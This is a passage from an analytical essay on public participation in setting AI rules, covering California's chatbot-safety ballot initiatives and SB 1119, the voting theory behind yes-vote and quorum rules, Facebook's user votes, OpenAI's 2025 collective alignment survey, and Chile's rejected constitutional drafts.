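| Independent audits | Yes, with public summaries | No | Yes, with confidential reports | Yes, with confidential reports |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | None specified | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | Yes (up to $5,000 or $15,000 per child in the June draft) |
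| Lawsuits by families | Yes, for at least $5,000 per violation or triple damages, whichever is greater | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Only over duties carried over from SB 243 | Yes, for actual harm from certain violations |
| Vote needed for the legislature to amend it | Simple majority | Two thirds | Two thirds | Simple majority |

OpenAI's first draft, like SB 243, gave special protection only to users the operator knew were minors. The merged initiative would have made companies estimate users' ages. SB 1119 instead relies mainly on an age signal that devices and app stores will send to software developers under another state law.

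The merged initiative added much to OpenAI's first draft, including parental controls and yearly risk assessments. But CalMatters reports that it dropped Common Sense Media's proposed bans on student smartphones in schools and on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also lowered penalties and let only the attorney general enforce the new duties. Families could still sue over actual harm under other state laws, but not through class actions.

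Much of the merged initiative depended on its definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that this left out mental distress. The June draft of SB 1119 included severe psychological harm that a company could reasonably foresee. They also objected that OpenAI would probably escape the initiative's rule on children's data because it was a nonprofit. That objection looks weaker, because California and Delaware had already agreed to let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company.

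### When the measure with more yes votes wins

The two original initiatives each included a clause stating that if voters approved both, the measure with more yes votes would take effect and the other would be void. OpenAI's draft named the California Kids AI Safety Act and declared the two measures to be in conflict, so a court would not have had to find an actual contradiction between them.

Under a clause like this, a measure can win even though most voters prefer its rival. Suppose 100 people vote on a strict measure and a mild one, and each votes yes on any measure they prefer to the current law.

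| Voters | Order of preference | Strict measure | Mild measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Strict, mild, no change | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Strict, no change, mild | Yes | No |
| 25 | Mild, no change, strict | No | Yes |
| 20 | No change, mild, strict | No | No |
| Total yes votes | | 55 | 65 |

Both measures pass, and the mild one takes effect because it has 10 more yes votes. In a head-to-head vote, the strict measure would beat the mild one 55 to 45. The strict measure also beats the existing law 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner, but the clause voids it. The 15 voters in the second row might think a mild measure is worse than none because it would make stronger rules harder to pass later.

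Voters compare each measure only with the existing law. Debian's developers avoided this problem by ranking all the options on one ballot. Under the California clause, supporters of the strict measure can help it only by voting against a mild measure they would accept. If 11 of the 40 voters in the first row did so, the mild measure would have 54 yes votes and the strict one would win. But this tactic is risky. If 16 of the 40 opposed the mild measure and a late advertising campaign turned six people against the strict one, each measure would get 49 votes and both would fail.

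If voters approve two competing measures, the clause gives priority to the one with more yes votes. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) write in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* that the measure with the higher majority would become law, but people often skip questions on a long ballot, so the measure with more yes votes can have the smaller majority. For example, a measure approved by 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million would defeat one approved by 5.1 million to 4.1 million, although the second has 55% support and the first only 52%.

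OpenAI's draft had an advantage under this clause because it mostly repeated rules that were about to take effect, so people who liked those rules had little reason to vote no. If it had received more yes votes than Common Sense Media's initiative, it would have blocked new restrictions even if a majority had also approved them. CalMatters reports that critics called OpenAI's move manipulative, but the draft's stated purpose was to protect the 2025 law from people who wanted to block it. The merger removed the risk of the new restrictions being blocked this way, and no vote was held to show which measure voters preferred.

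### What a proposer can get past voters

A single initiative on the ballot still gives its author a lot of influence. In 1978 the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal described this influence with what scholars now call the agenda-setter model. A proposer drafts a law, and voters can only accept it or keep the existing one. The proposer does best by offering the version closest to its own wishes that a majority prefers to the existing law.

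Chatbot rules for minors can be rated on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (no chatbots for minors). Suppose the existing law is at 3, the median voter wants 6, and everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own position. The median voter is 3 points from the existing law, so they prefer anything between 3 and 9 to it. A proposer who wants a complete ban can offer 8.9 and win, because the median voter and everyone who wants stricter rules than the median voter form a majority that prefers 8.9 to 3.

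If the existing law is at *q* and the median voter wants a stricter rule, *m*, the proposer can pass almost anything up to 2*m* − *q*. So the further the existing law is from what voters want, the more they will accept to replace it. If the law in the example were at 1, voters would prefer even a complete ban to keeping it. A proposer who wants 5 offers 5, and one who wants weaker rules than the existing ones cannot get them passed.

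In this model, winning a vote shows that most voters prefer a measure to the existing law, but not that it is what they want. In a legislature where anyone can propose an amendment, someone could propose changing 8.9 to 6 and win. Open amendments favor the median legislator, though, whose position may be quite different from the median voter's.

The critics' complaint about the merged initiative fits the model well. Voters who wanted strong protections might have approved it because it did more than SB 243, even if they preferred a version that let families sue over the new duties. Few voters would have studied the enforcement clauses, so a drafter could have written them to suit AI companies without losing many votes. This is a guess, however, because nobody asked these voters. When Klaus and colleagues polled Californians in 2025, 46% were concerned about family members using AI for companionship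 and 43% were not, so the median voter may have wanted only modest changes.

Real proposers also have to leave a margin for error. Klaus and colleagues report that voters tend to vote no when in doubt, and that only 35% of the 401 initiatives on California ballots since 1911 have passed. Including proposals that never reached the ballot, about one in 15 became law.

OpenAI's first draft suggests a motive that the simple model leaves out. A proposer content with existing law has no reason to propose anything unless a rival has a measure on the ballot. It can then gain by offering a near copy of existing law, because the yes-vote clause might cancel the rival's measure.

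### Initiatives as threats

An initiative can change the law even if nobody votes on it. Suppose again that the law is at 3 and the legislature is happy with it. A group that wants 10 has an initiative that would move the law to 9, with an even chance of passing. On average, going to the ballot would put the law at 6, halfway between 3 and 9. If the campaign would cost the group the equivalent of one point on the scale, going to the ballot is worth as much to the group as a bill at 5 that is sure to pass.

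The legislature faces an even chance of ending up 6 points from what it wants, an average of 3 points, so it would accept a bill positioned as high as 6 to avoid the vote. If both sides care only about the average result, any bill between 5 and 6 leaves them better off than a vote would. The initiative would then have changed the law without reaching the ballot. California makes such bargains easier. According to Klaus and colleagues, about a decade ago the legislature gave sponsors a way to withdraw an initiative before the election.

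Steyer spoke openly of using both a ballot initiative and legislation, and the initiative's sponsors halted their campaign while legislators worked on a bill. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 1119 sought to build on the initiative's framework, and the final law, like the initiative, includes risk assessments, parental controls and audits. In a statement endorsing the bill, OpenAI presented it as building partly on the company's work on the initiative (quoted in Novak, 2026, *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed*).

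But there are good reasons to doubt that the threat produced the law. Before anyone filed an initiative, Newsom had promised a new bill and Common Sense Media had planned one. Legislators had other reasons to act, including lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and a letter from 42 state attorneys general to AI companies in December 2025. The deadline to qualify for the November ballot was June 25, more than two months before the legislature passed SB 1119. By the time the bill passed, the sponsors could only have threatened a vote at a later election.

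The merged initiative was also an unusual way to put pressure on the legislature. John Bennett, one of the letter's signers, said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that advocates usually start with an extremely strong proposal and use it to bargain with the legislature. This initiative was weaker than many legislators wanted. Joining with OpenAI probably improved the measure's chances, because it gave Common Sense Media a rich ally and removed a likely opponent, but it also gave legislators who disliked strict rules less to fear.

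Legislators who wanted strict rules had the opposite worry, that the initiative might lock weaker ones into law. They could prevent that by passing their own bill first. Bennett and colleagues asked for something similar, hoping the initiative would lead to more thorough proposals that session. SB 1119 gave families more ways to sue than the merged initiative would have, which fits better with legislators trying to prevent weaker rules than with their giving in to the sponsors. Still, the order of events isn't enough to separate the initiative's effect from the other pressures on legislators to pass a bill.

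### The cost of correcting mistakes

How much a badly drafted rule matters depends partly on how hard it is to fix, so it matters whether the merged initiative was a statute or a constitutional amendment. The California Secretary of State (2026) classified it as an initiative statute, which needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022, or 546,651. CalMatters described it as a constitutional amendment and gave the requirement as 874,641 signatures, which is the 8% needed for an amendment. An earlier printing of the same story in The Almanac gave the correct figure.

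Padilla objected that putting the rules in the constitution would make them unnecessarily hard to revise. The merged initiative would have created a statute, not a constitutional amendment, but it would still have been hard to revise. In California, the legislature can't change a voter-approved statute without asking voters again unless the initiative allows it. The merged initiative allowed changes with a two-thirds vote in each house and the governor's signature, as long as they were "consistent with and further the purposes" of the measure.

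Under that rule, 14 of the 40 senators or 27 of the 80 Assembly members could have blocked an amendment. SB 1119 received more than two thirds of the vote in both houses, so the voting requirement might not have stopped it. The condition about purposes could have been a bigger obstacle. If legislators had widened "severe harm" to include mental distress, or let families sue over the new duties, an AI company could have argued in court that the amendment changed the measure's purpose. Bennett and colleagues expected extensive litigation over those words.

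The drafters created this difficulty, since initiatives don't have to be so rigid. Common Sense Media's original initiative would have let the legislature amend it by simple majority, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence and its developers*. Even so, sponsors cannot rewrite an initiative once people have begun signing the petition, so if critics then find a flaw, voters must accept it or reject the whole measure.

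Legislators could revise SB 1119 while they considered it. In July, TechNet, a trade association, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243. The final version reduces the overlap by deleting SB 243's separate duties toward users whom an operator knows to be minors. The merged initiative would have kept those duties alongside its new ones, with different definitions and different rules about who could sue. Bennett and colleagues thought the overlapping definitions would make the measure harder to enforce, though the duties did not necessarily contradict each other.

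Making rules hard to change has some merit. A simple majority can weaken SB 1119 next year as well as repair it. If voters distrust the legislature or expect heavy lobbying, they might reasonably want a two-thirds rule to protect what they have approved. Such a rule is more useful when the text is strong and unlikely to become outdated as the technology changes, but Bennett worried that chatbots would develop new dangers within a year or two.

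### Money, lobbying and persuasion

Collecting enough signatures for this measure would cost about $8.2 million, based on Ballotpedia's average for California in 2024 of $15.08 per required signature. OpenAI reportedly pledged at least $10 million, which would pay for the petition but is little for a contested campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, a successful initiative that exempted them from a state law on employment benefits. But the merged initiative might not have faced a contest on that scale, because OpenAI had become a sponsor and the critics were mostly nonprofits.

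People without such money can file an initiative but rarely get further. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, used chatbots for legal help in writing two initiatives to create state AI watchdogs. SFist reports that OpenAI looked into his background and asked the state's campaign-ethics commission to investigate his links to the technology industry. His stepsister worked for Anthropic, which opposed his measures and denied any involvement. Oldham said the connection was a coincidence and withdrew both initiatives, citing "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

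Going to the legislature cost the public less than a ballot initiative, but AI companies had influence there too. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift on state AI regulations*, describes tense negotiations between OpenAI and the bill's authors. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Forlini also reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. If that is right, the exemption may make sense for a company with no young customers, but less sense if minors use the product anyway.

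The bill became narrower in its last two months. The June draft required operators to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered. According to Padilla's summary, the final version requires this only when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows that the child has harmed themselves. The June draft also gave families a broader right to sue. Novak, citing Politico, writes that legislators narrowed that right on the Friday before the final vote, the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether Altman's efforts affected the text.

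Padilla had argued that legislative hearings would let the public comment on the rules. The committee hearings and floor sessions that CalMatters lists from April to August took only 89 minutes in all, while Wicks said that she and her colleagues had negotiated with interested groups for months. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had also bargained in private, and Bennett complained that they had left out the advocates who had worked on earlier bills. Unlike them, the legislature published successive drafts, so outsiders can at least see what changed between June and August, even if they can't tell who asked for the changes.

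AI could change the balance between money and public support in initiative campaigns. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI will make initiatives cheaper to draft, help campaigns find likely signers, and let them send each voter a different argument. He fears that voters will no longer hear the same debate and that fake supporters will drown out ordinary civic groups. He suggests labels on AI-generated political content and a cooling-off period between qualifying and voting. California already leaves more than four months between its June qualifying deadline and the November election.

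Oldham's case supports only the first part of this argument, because chatbots helped him write two initiatives but did not get him the signatures. David Altman's essay makes predictions about campaigns and does not measure how much AI-generated messages change votes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded after the November 2026 elections that AI disinformation had not disrupted them. That finding is reassuring about fabrications such as fake recordings, but a campaign can also use AI to send true or one-sided arguments, which may change votes without visible disruption. An initiative sponsored by an AI company would raise a further problem if voters asked that company's chatbot how to vote on it.

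The merged initiative was not on the November ballot, so Californians did not face that situation. According to the Cato Institute, the closest the country came to a direct vote on AI was a set of measures on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Voters approved most of these restrictions, including 21 in Ohio. The measures concerned where companies may build, so chatbot behavior remained up to legislatures and the companies themselves.

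## Facebook's user votes and OpenAI's surveys of public opinion

Companies that write their own rules can still consult their users. Facebook let its users worldwide vote on its governing documents three times, once in 2009 and twice in 2012, and promised to follow the result if enough of them took part. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 but kept the decision for itself. Facebook's documents dealt with privacy and users' rights, not AI, but a company that held a worldwide referendum on AI norms would face many of the same difficulties.

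### Facebook's three votes

The first vote followed a backlash over who controls users' personal information. On February 26, 2009, Facebook (2009) published a list of ten principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities to replace its terms of use, and invited comments for 30 days. Users would then vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Later changes could also go to a vote if they drew enough comments, more than 7,000 according to Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012).

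Facebook excluded decisions about the timing and rollout of products from its user votes. It also announced a user council, but planned to invite the founding members itself from the people who had written the most insightful comments.

In all three votes, users chose between the existing documents and a version that Facebook had revised.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
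| Users | 200 million | Over 900 million | Over 1 billion |
| Votes needed for a binding result | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Result | 74% for the new version | 87% for the old version | 88% for the old version |
| Facebook's decision | Adopt the new version | Adopt the new version | Adopt the new version and end the votes |

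The Associated Press' *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (2009) reports that users had cast about 609,000 votes by the last morning of the 2009 vote. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports that Facebook planned to follow the result, although it was only advisory, and would consider lowering the turnout threshold. Three years later the threshold was still 30%. Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the company had not changed the process since 2009, although the number of users had more than quadrupled.

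In June 2012, 297,883 people voted to keep the old documents, according to the company's statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook adopted the new ones the same day it announced the result. In December, users voted 589,141 to 79,731 against changes that included ending user votes (ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012)). Facebook overrode both majorities, although it had followed an advisory result from a smaller majority that it agreed with.

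Facebook justified ending the votes by telling users that the system had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", as quoted in AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). A trigger based on the number of comments does give campaigners a reason to collect as many as possible, whatever they contain. Schrage also argued that the company now answered to regulators. It had agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and Ireland's data protection authority had audited it too. But an audit checks whether a company keeps its promises and obeys the law, not whether users like the rules.

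*Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) adds that the seven-day comment period before the December vote led Facebook to clarify how it shared information with its affiliates. User comments therefore had some effect on the final text, even though the votes had none.

In 2012, the Oxford Internet Institute published a harsher view from a critic who called the vote a farce. The critic said Facebook had notified only the 2 million users who had "liked" its governance page. Even if all of them had voted, they would have supplied less than 1% of the votes needed. But better publicity might not have helped much. Facebook says it promoted the December vote through emails and news feeds, and turnout was still 0.07%.

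### How a turnout quorum can reward staying home

The usual argument for a quorum is that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't decide for everyone. Facebook had good reason to worry about this, since its voters were self-selected and an advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had urged users to vote no in December. But votes against a proposal also count toward a turnout quorum, so opponents can help it pass by voting against it.

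Suppose a community of 1,000 members votes on the norm "disclose AI assistance", and the result is valid only if at least 300 vote. If fewer than 300 vote, the existing rule stays and contributors don't have to disclose anything. Two hundred members support the norm, 120 oppose it and the rest don't vote.

| | Yes | No | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All opponents vote | 200 | 120 | 320 | Norm adopted |
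| 21 opponents stay home | 200 | 99 | 299 | Existing rule stays |
| All opponents stay home | 200 | 0 | 200 | Existing rule stays |

Supporters outnumber opponents by 5 to 3, so the opponents lose if everyone votes. But they win if 21 of them don't vote, or even if none of them do. An organized boycott also makes the ballot less secret, because anyone who votes is probably a supporter. The community learns less about its members' views too, since nobody can tell a boycotter from someone who doesn't care.

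Staying home is risky for opponents when supporters can meet the quorum on their own. If 310 members support the norm and 330 oppose it, the opponents win if they vote, but the norm passes 310 to 0 if they stay home. They therefore have to guess the turnout before deciding whether to vote.

Facebook's rule reversed these incentives. A low turnout returned the decision to the company, which had written the new documents, instead of keeping the old ones in force. The users who could gain by not voting were therefore the ones who wanted the change. If 290 million of Facebook's billion users had voted for the old documents in December 2012 and 20 million for the new ones, turnout would have been 31% and Facebook would have had to keep the old documents. If 15 million of the 20 million had not voted, turnout would have been 29.5% and Facebook could have adopted the new ones. Actual turnout was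 too low for this tactic to matter.

A rule that kept the old documents in force whenever turnout fell short would have been worse for the company. At the turnouts Facebook got, any proposal that attracted 7,000 comments would have failed, so the company could hardly have updated its terms.

Debian's quorum, which counts only an option's supporters, would have avoided both problems. For a billion users, its square-root formula requires about 47,400 supporters. If the old documents had been the default option, Facebook's December proposal would have met this quorum with its 79,731 supporters, then lost to the old documents by more than 7 to 1. The drawback is that 0.07% of users would have bound the company on behalf of everyone else.

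Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later consulted the public through deliberative forums it built with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, according to Rose, who used to work there. The forums have since grown into a joint effort by several companies to ask people around the world how to design AI. They use groups intended to be representative, so they don't depend on millions of users turning out. Unlike Facebook's votes, they could not bind the company even in theory.

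### Altman's elected board

In 2016 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, told the *New Yorker* about a plan to let large parts of the world "elect representatives to a new governance board". He explained that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Marcus, a critic of the company, repeated the statement in 2024 in *Sam Altman, then and now* to ask what had become of the plan.

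No such election has taken place. In a later interview that The New Atlantis quotes, Altman still thought that society should decide what AI systems may do, but he described a different procedure, in which representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions would write a governing document for developers to follow. Citizens would at most have an indirect say through the governments they elect, and people in countries without free elections would have none.

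In his brief 2016 statement, Altman did not specify who could vote, how many seats the board would have or whether it could overrule OpenAI. Low turnout would be another problem. If ChatGPT's billion monthly users voted at the rate of Facebook's users in December 2012, about 670,000 people would choose the board, and a well-organized campaign could win most of the seats. Unlike Facebook's votes, which produced no binding decision, an election without a quorum would still produce a board, but it could not easily claim to speak for the 99.93% of users who had not voted.

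### OpenAI's 2025 survey

OpenAI surveyed people instead. In February 2025 it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. For *Collective alignment* (2025), which followed in August, the company recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could write their comments in their own language.

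Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average.

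The 80% agreement does not mean that 80% of people approve of the Model Spec. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, someone who ranked them at random would have agreed with the model about half the time. The model was also trained on human preference data, so its interpretation of the document may have favored what people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that the result could change with a different model. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

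OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the document and kept those that brought its own ranking closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. Only the second approach showed that participants would want a model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one researcher can read only so many comments, so this approach would be hard to use with a much larger public.

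OpenAI's staff then decided what to adopt. They weighed participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, and dangers the survey could not measure, such as mass manipulation. The company was least likely to accept changes to rules high in the Model Spec's order of authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

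LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarizes the main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted models to write political content for particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because this could help campaigns target individuals on a large scale. Participants also favored allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change for further research and product work.

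The refusals are defensible. OpenAI points out that participants judged each answer in isolation and might have supported erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence. A million tailored political messages could affect an election, even if one person's request for one looks harmless. But OpenAI could have put these arguments to the participants and asked them again. It also did not show them the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have accepted the new wording or the reasons for the refusals.

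Within two months OpenAI said that it would allow erotica after all. Altman defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), meaning that adults should be free to decide for themselves. Nobody elected OpenAI to write the rules it does impose, so the same objection applies to them. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI behavior is shaped, but the company's staff still choose which public preferences to put into the document.

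OpenAI has since run a follow-up study but has not held a second round of public proposals for the Model Spec. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written in the first study. They also report a test in which 982 people, 685 of them from the original group, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria favored one answer over another, people preferred that answer a little over 60% of the time.

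The criteria often conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues therefore also published a shorter list with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. Anthropic did not attempt this kind of consistency in its experiment with public principles. However, the shorter list disadvantages minorities because, as Hitzig and colleagues warn, it often reflects the dominant views among the people they surveyed.

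### The arithmetic of a sample of 1,000

A survey of 1,000 people may seem far too small to represent a billion users. If the people are a random sample, however, the size of the population hardly matters. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of people in the sample and *p* is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is largest when opinion is evenly split. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, it is about 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If half the sample supports a norm, the true figure is therefore probably between 47% and 53%.

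The population size, *N*, affects the margin of error only through a correction factor, √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)). The factor is 0.995 for a city of 100,000 people and almost exactly 1 for a billion users, so the margin is 3.1 points in both cases. Halving the margin requires surveying four times as many people.

Smaller groups within the sample have much larger margins of error. The margin would be about 5.4 points for the third of participants who lived in the United States, and about 14 for a country with 50 participants. The participants in OpenAI's survey also saw different prompts, and Hitzig and colleagues report an average of 16.7 participants for each prompt's criteria. Even a random sample that small would have a margin of about 24 points. The survey could therefore measure broad patterns across hundreds of prompts much better than public opinion on any one of them.

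All these figures assume random sampling, but OpenAI's sample was not random. Participants had to volunteer and read English, which Hitzig and colleagues say limits how far the results apply to other people. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users read English, and 60% of them support a norm, compared with 40% of the other users. True support is then 44%. A survey of 1,000 English readers would probably show about 60% support, which is 16 points too high, with a margin of error of only 3 points. Surveying 100,000 English readers would shrink the margin of error, but the result would still be about 16 points too high.

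Facebook's votes had a more extreme form of this problem. A random sample of 668,872 people would have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, but the December voters had all cared enough to take part. Facebook would have learned more about what its users thought of the new documents by surveying 1,000 of them at random. However, the 589,141 people who voted for the old documents were also trying to stop the company from adopting the new ones, and under the published rules they could have done so if enough others had joined them.

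### Sampled and elected panels compared

OpenAI's survey participants could not stop the company in this way, because they had no power over the result. A sampled panel with authority, like the one Frazier proposes for choosing model constitutions, would have more influence. Its members would still differ from those of the elected board Altman described in how they join, whom they resemble and how they can lose their seats.

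Anyone who meets the rules may stand for an elected panel, but candidates need time, confidence and usually money or a following, so the winners are rarely typical of the voters. Nobody can stand for a sampled panel, which keeps out ambitious people and lobbyists' candidates. It also keeps out someone who has spent years studying how chatbots affect teenagers, unless they happen to be drawn.

A sampled panel can resemble the public closely if it is large enough and most of the people invited agree to serve. In a random panel of 100, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have five members on average and a 0.6% chance of having none. In a panel of seven, the size of Gentoo's council, the chance of having none is about 70%. Organizers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups get them. Voters choosing a panel may prefer seven people who understand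 the technology to seven who resemble the public.

Elected and sampled panels differ most in what happens after a bad decision. Voters can replace an elected member at the next election, so members who want to keep their seats have a reason to explain unpopular votes. Members of a sampled panel normally leave when their term ends, however well or badly they served. This frees them from campaign donors and party pressure, but people outside the panel cannot punish them for ignoring the public. Their decisions may still match what the public would want, because the panel resembles the public, but only a careful selection procedure guarantees this.

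Someone therefore has to supervise the selection. If a company recruits the panel, chooses the questions and writes the briefing material, the members may be representative and still have little chance to raise anything the company wants to avoid. OpenAI selected the prompts for its survey in advance and acknowledges that they shaped the feedback. An elected board could have added its own questions and publicly asked OpenAI why it had turned down a popular change.

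Elections don't guarantee accountability either. If less than 0.1% of users vote, board members mainly have to please the organized groups that do. Voters also have to know what the board decided, and few people follow changes to a document like the Model Spec. Accountability to users would be strongest where many of them are affected and paying attention, as in a dispute over privacy. It would be weak on technical clauses, where a sampled panel with time to study the subject might do better.

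### How much power each company handed over

The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* divides the transfer of power from a company to the public into six levels.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company, which chooses when to consult and how to interpret the result |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set beforehand |
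| 3 | Makes decisions that the company cannot veto, as long as they are feasible and within the agreed subject |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a condition set beforehand is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how the company uses such processes |

The paper places Anthropic's experiment at roughly Level 1, along with Meta's forums. It rates the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, at Level 4 because the board's rulings on those posts bind the company. The board's advice on wider policy is not binding and rates only Level 1. The paper notes that the board was never designed to be representative. Meta has therefore given a panel of experts more power over particular cases than it gives the public in its forums.

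By the same criteria, OpenAI's survey belongs at Level 1, which is defined by influence through a decision that somebody else makes. The company decided when to hold the survey, what to ask and how to interpret the answers, and participants never produced a text that OpenAI could have adopted unchanged. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, but the company decided whether to make them.

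Facebook's votes are harder to rate because their rules fit one level and their results fit another. The rules resembled Level 4, since 7,000 comments would trigger a vote and 30% turnout would make it binding. But none of the three votes came near that turnout, so they only informed the company, as at Level 1. They never reached Level 5 because users did not control the voting system itself. Facebook asked users whether to abolish the system, and abolished it even though 88% of those who voted chose to keep the old rules.

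The levels measure how much power a process has, and the framework assesses the quality of the process separately. According to the paper, moving a weak process to a higher level can commit a company to a poorly made decision. If Facebook had treated its last vote as binding, it would have obeyed a tiny, self-selected group. OpenAI's participants came from more varied backgrounds than a volunteer electorate might, but they had no chance to discuss the questions or hear expert advice. Both processes would have needed improvement before they could safely take on more authority.

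OpenAI could move to Level 2 without holding an election. It would have to let participants work on the wording, adopt their text by default, and announce beforehand the grounds on which it might refuse. A rule against tools for mass political targeting could be one of those grounds. A general wish to do more research, which was part of why OpenAI delayed the change on erotica, would be harder to include because the company could cite it against almost any proposal.

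## Chile's two elected drafting bodies and the referendums that rejected their texts

A government could go further than OpenAI has and require companies to train their AI models on a constitution that the public helped write. One such proposal would cover every model used in a country above a certain size or capability, whether a company or a public agency ran it. AI systems would then gain some of the authority of a national constitution, which people accept partly because they see it as their own work. Special courts would apply the text to particular cases, and developers would use the rulings to train later models.

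The drafting would follow what the political theorist Jon Elster calls an hourglass, with wide public involvement at the start and the end and a small group in the middle. People would first learn about AI and contribute ideas through hearings and online consultations. Experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups would then write the text, largely in private so that they could negotiate freely. Finally, the public would debate and ratify the draft.

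Elections have only a small part in this plan, which does not call for voters to choose the drafters and would let either a referendum or an elected body ratify the text. Chile relied on elections much more heavily. Between 2020 and 2023, Chileans twice elected a body to draft a national constitution and twice rejected the result in a referendum. A national constitution covers far more than AI norms, but a public constitution for AI would also be a long text that voters could only accept or reject as a whole.

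### Five votes in just over three years

Chile's constitution dates from 1980, when Augusto Pinochet ruled as dictator, though later governments amended it many times. After mass protests in 2019, the main parties agreed to ask voters whether they wanted a new one. The table gives the certified referendum results published by Chile's electoral court, the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, in its *Memoria 2023* (2024).

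| Date | Vote | Voting | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Whether to write a new constitution | Voluntary | About 51% | 78.31% yes |
| May 2021 | Election of a 155-member convention | Voluntary | About 43% | Majority for lists of independents and social movements |
| September 2022 | Whether to adopt the convention's text | Compulsory | 86% | 61.89% no |
| May 2023 | Election of a 51-member council | Compulsory | 85% | Majority for right-wing lists |
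| December 2023 | Whether to adopt the council's text | Compulsory | 85% | 55.79% no |

The first ballot also asked who should write the constitution. A fully elected convention won 79.18% of the vote, against 20.82% for a mixed one in which sitting legislators would have held half the seats. The elected convention had seats reserved for Indigenous peoples and rules to balance the numbers of men and women.

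After the first rejection, most parties held that the 2020 vote for a new constitution still stood, and they designed a more controlled procedure. Congress set limits that applied to every later stage. It also appointed an Expert Commission, with members from all the political forces in Congress, to write a first draft. An elected Constitutional Council then worked from that draft. The experts could propose changes to the council's version, but the council had the final say.

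Unlike the convention, the council had a right-wing majority. The far-right Republican Party won 35.42% of the vote and the traditional right 21.07%, against 28.57% for the main left-wing list, according to La Verdad de Monagas (2023), a Venezuelan newspaper. The left-wing president, Gabriel Boric, warned that the process could not be about "vendettas". OnCuba News' *Chilenos rechazan otra propuesta de Constitución* (2023) reports that right-wing parties wrote most of the text, and that after voters rejected it, both the government's side and the opposition ruled out a third attempt. The amended 1980 constitution is still in force.

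### A different electorate

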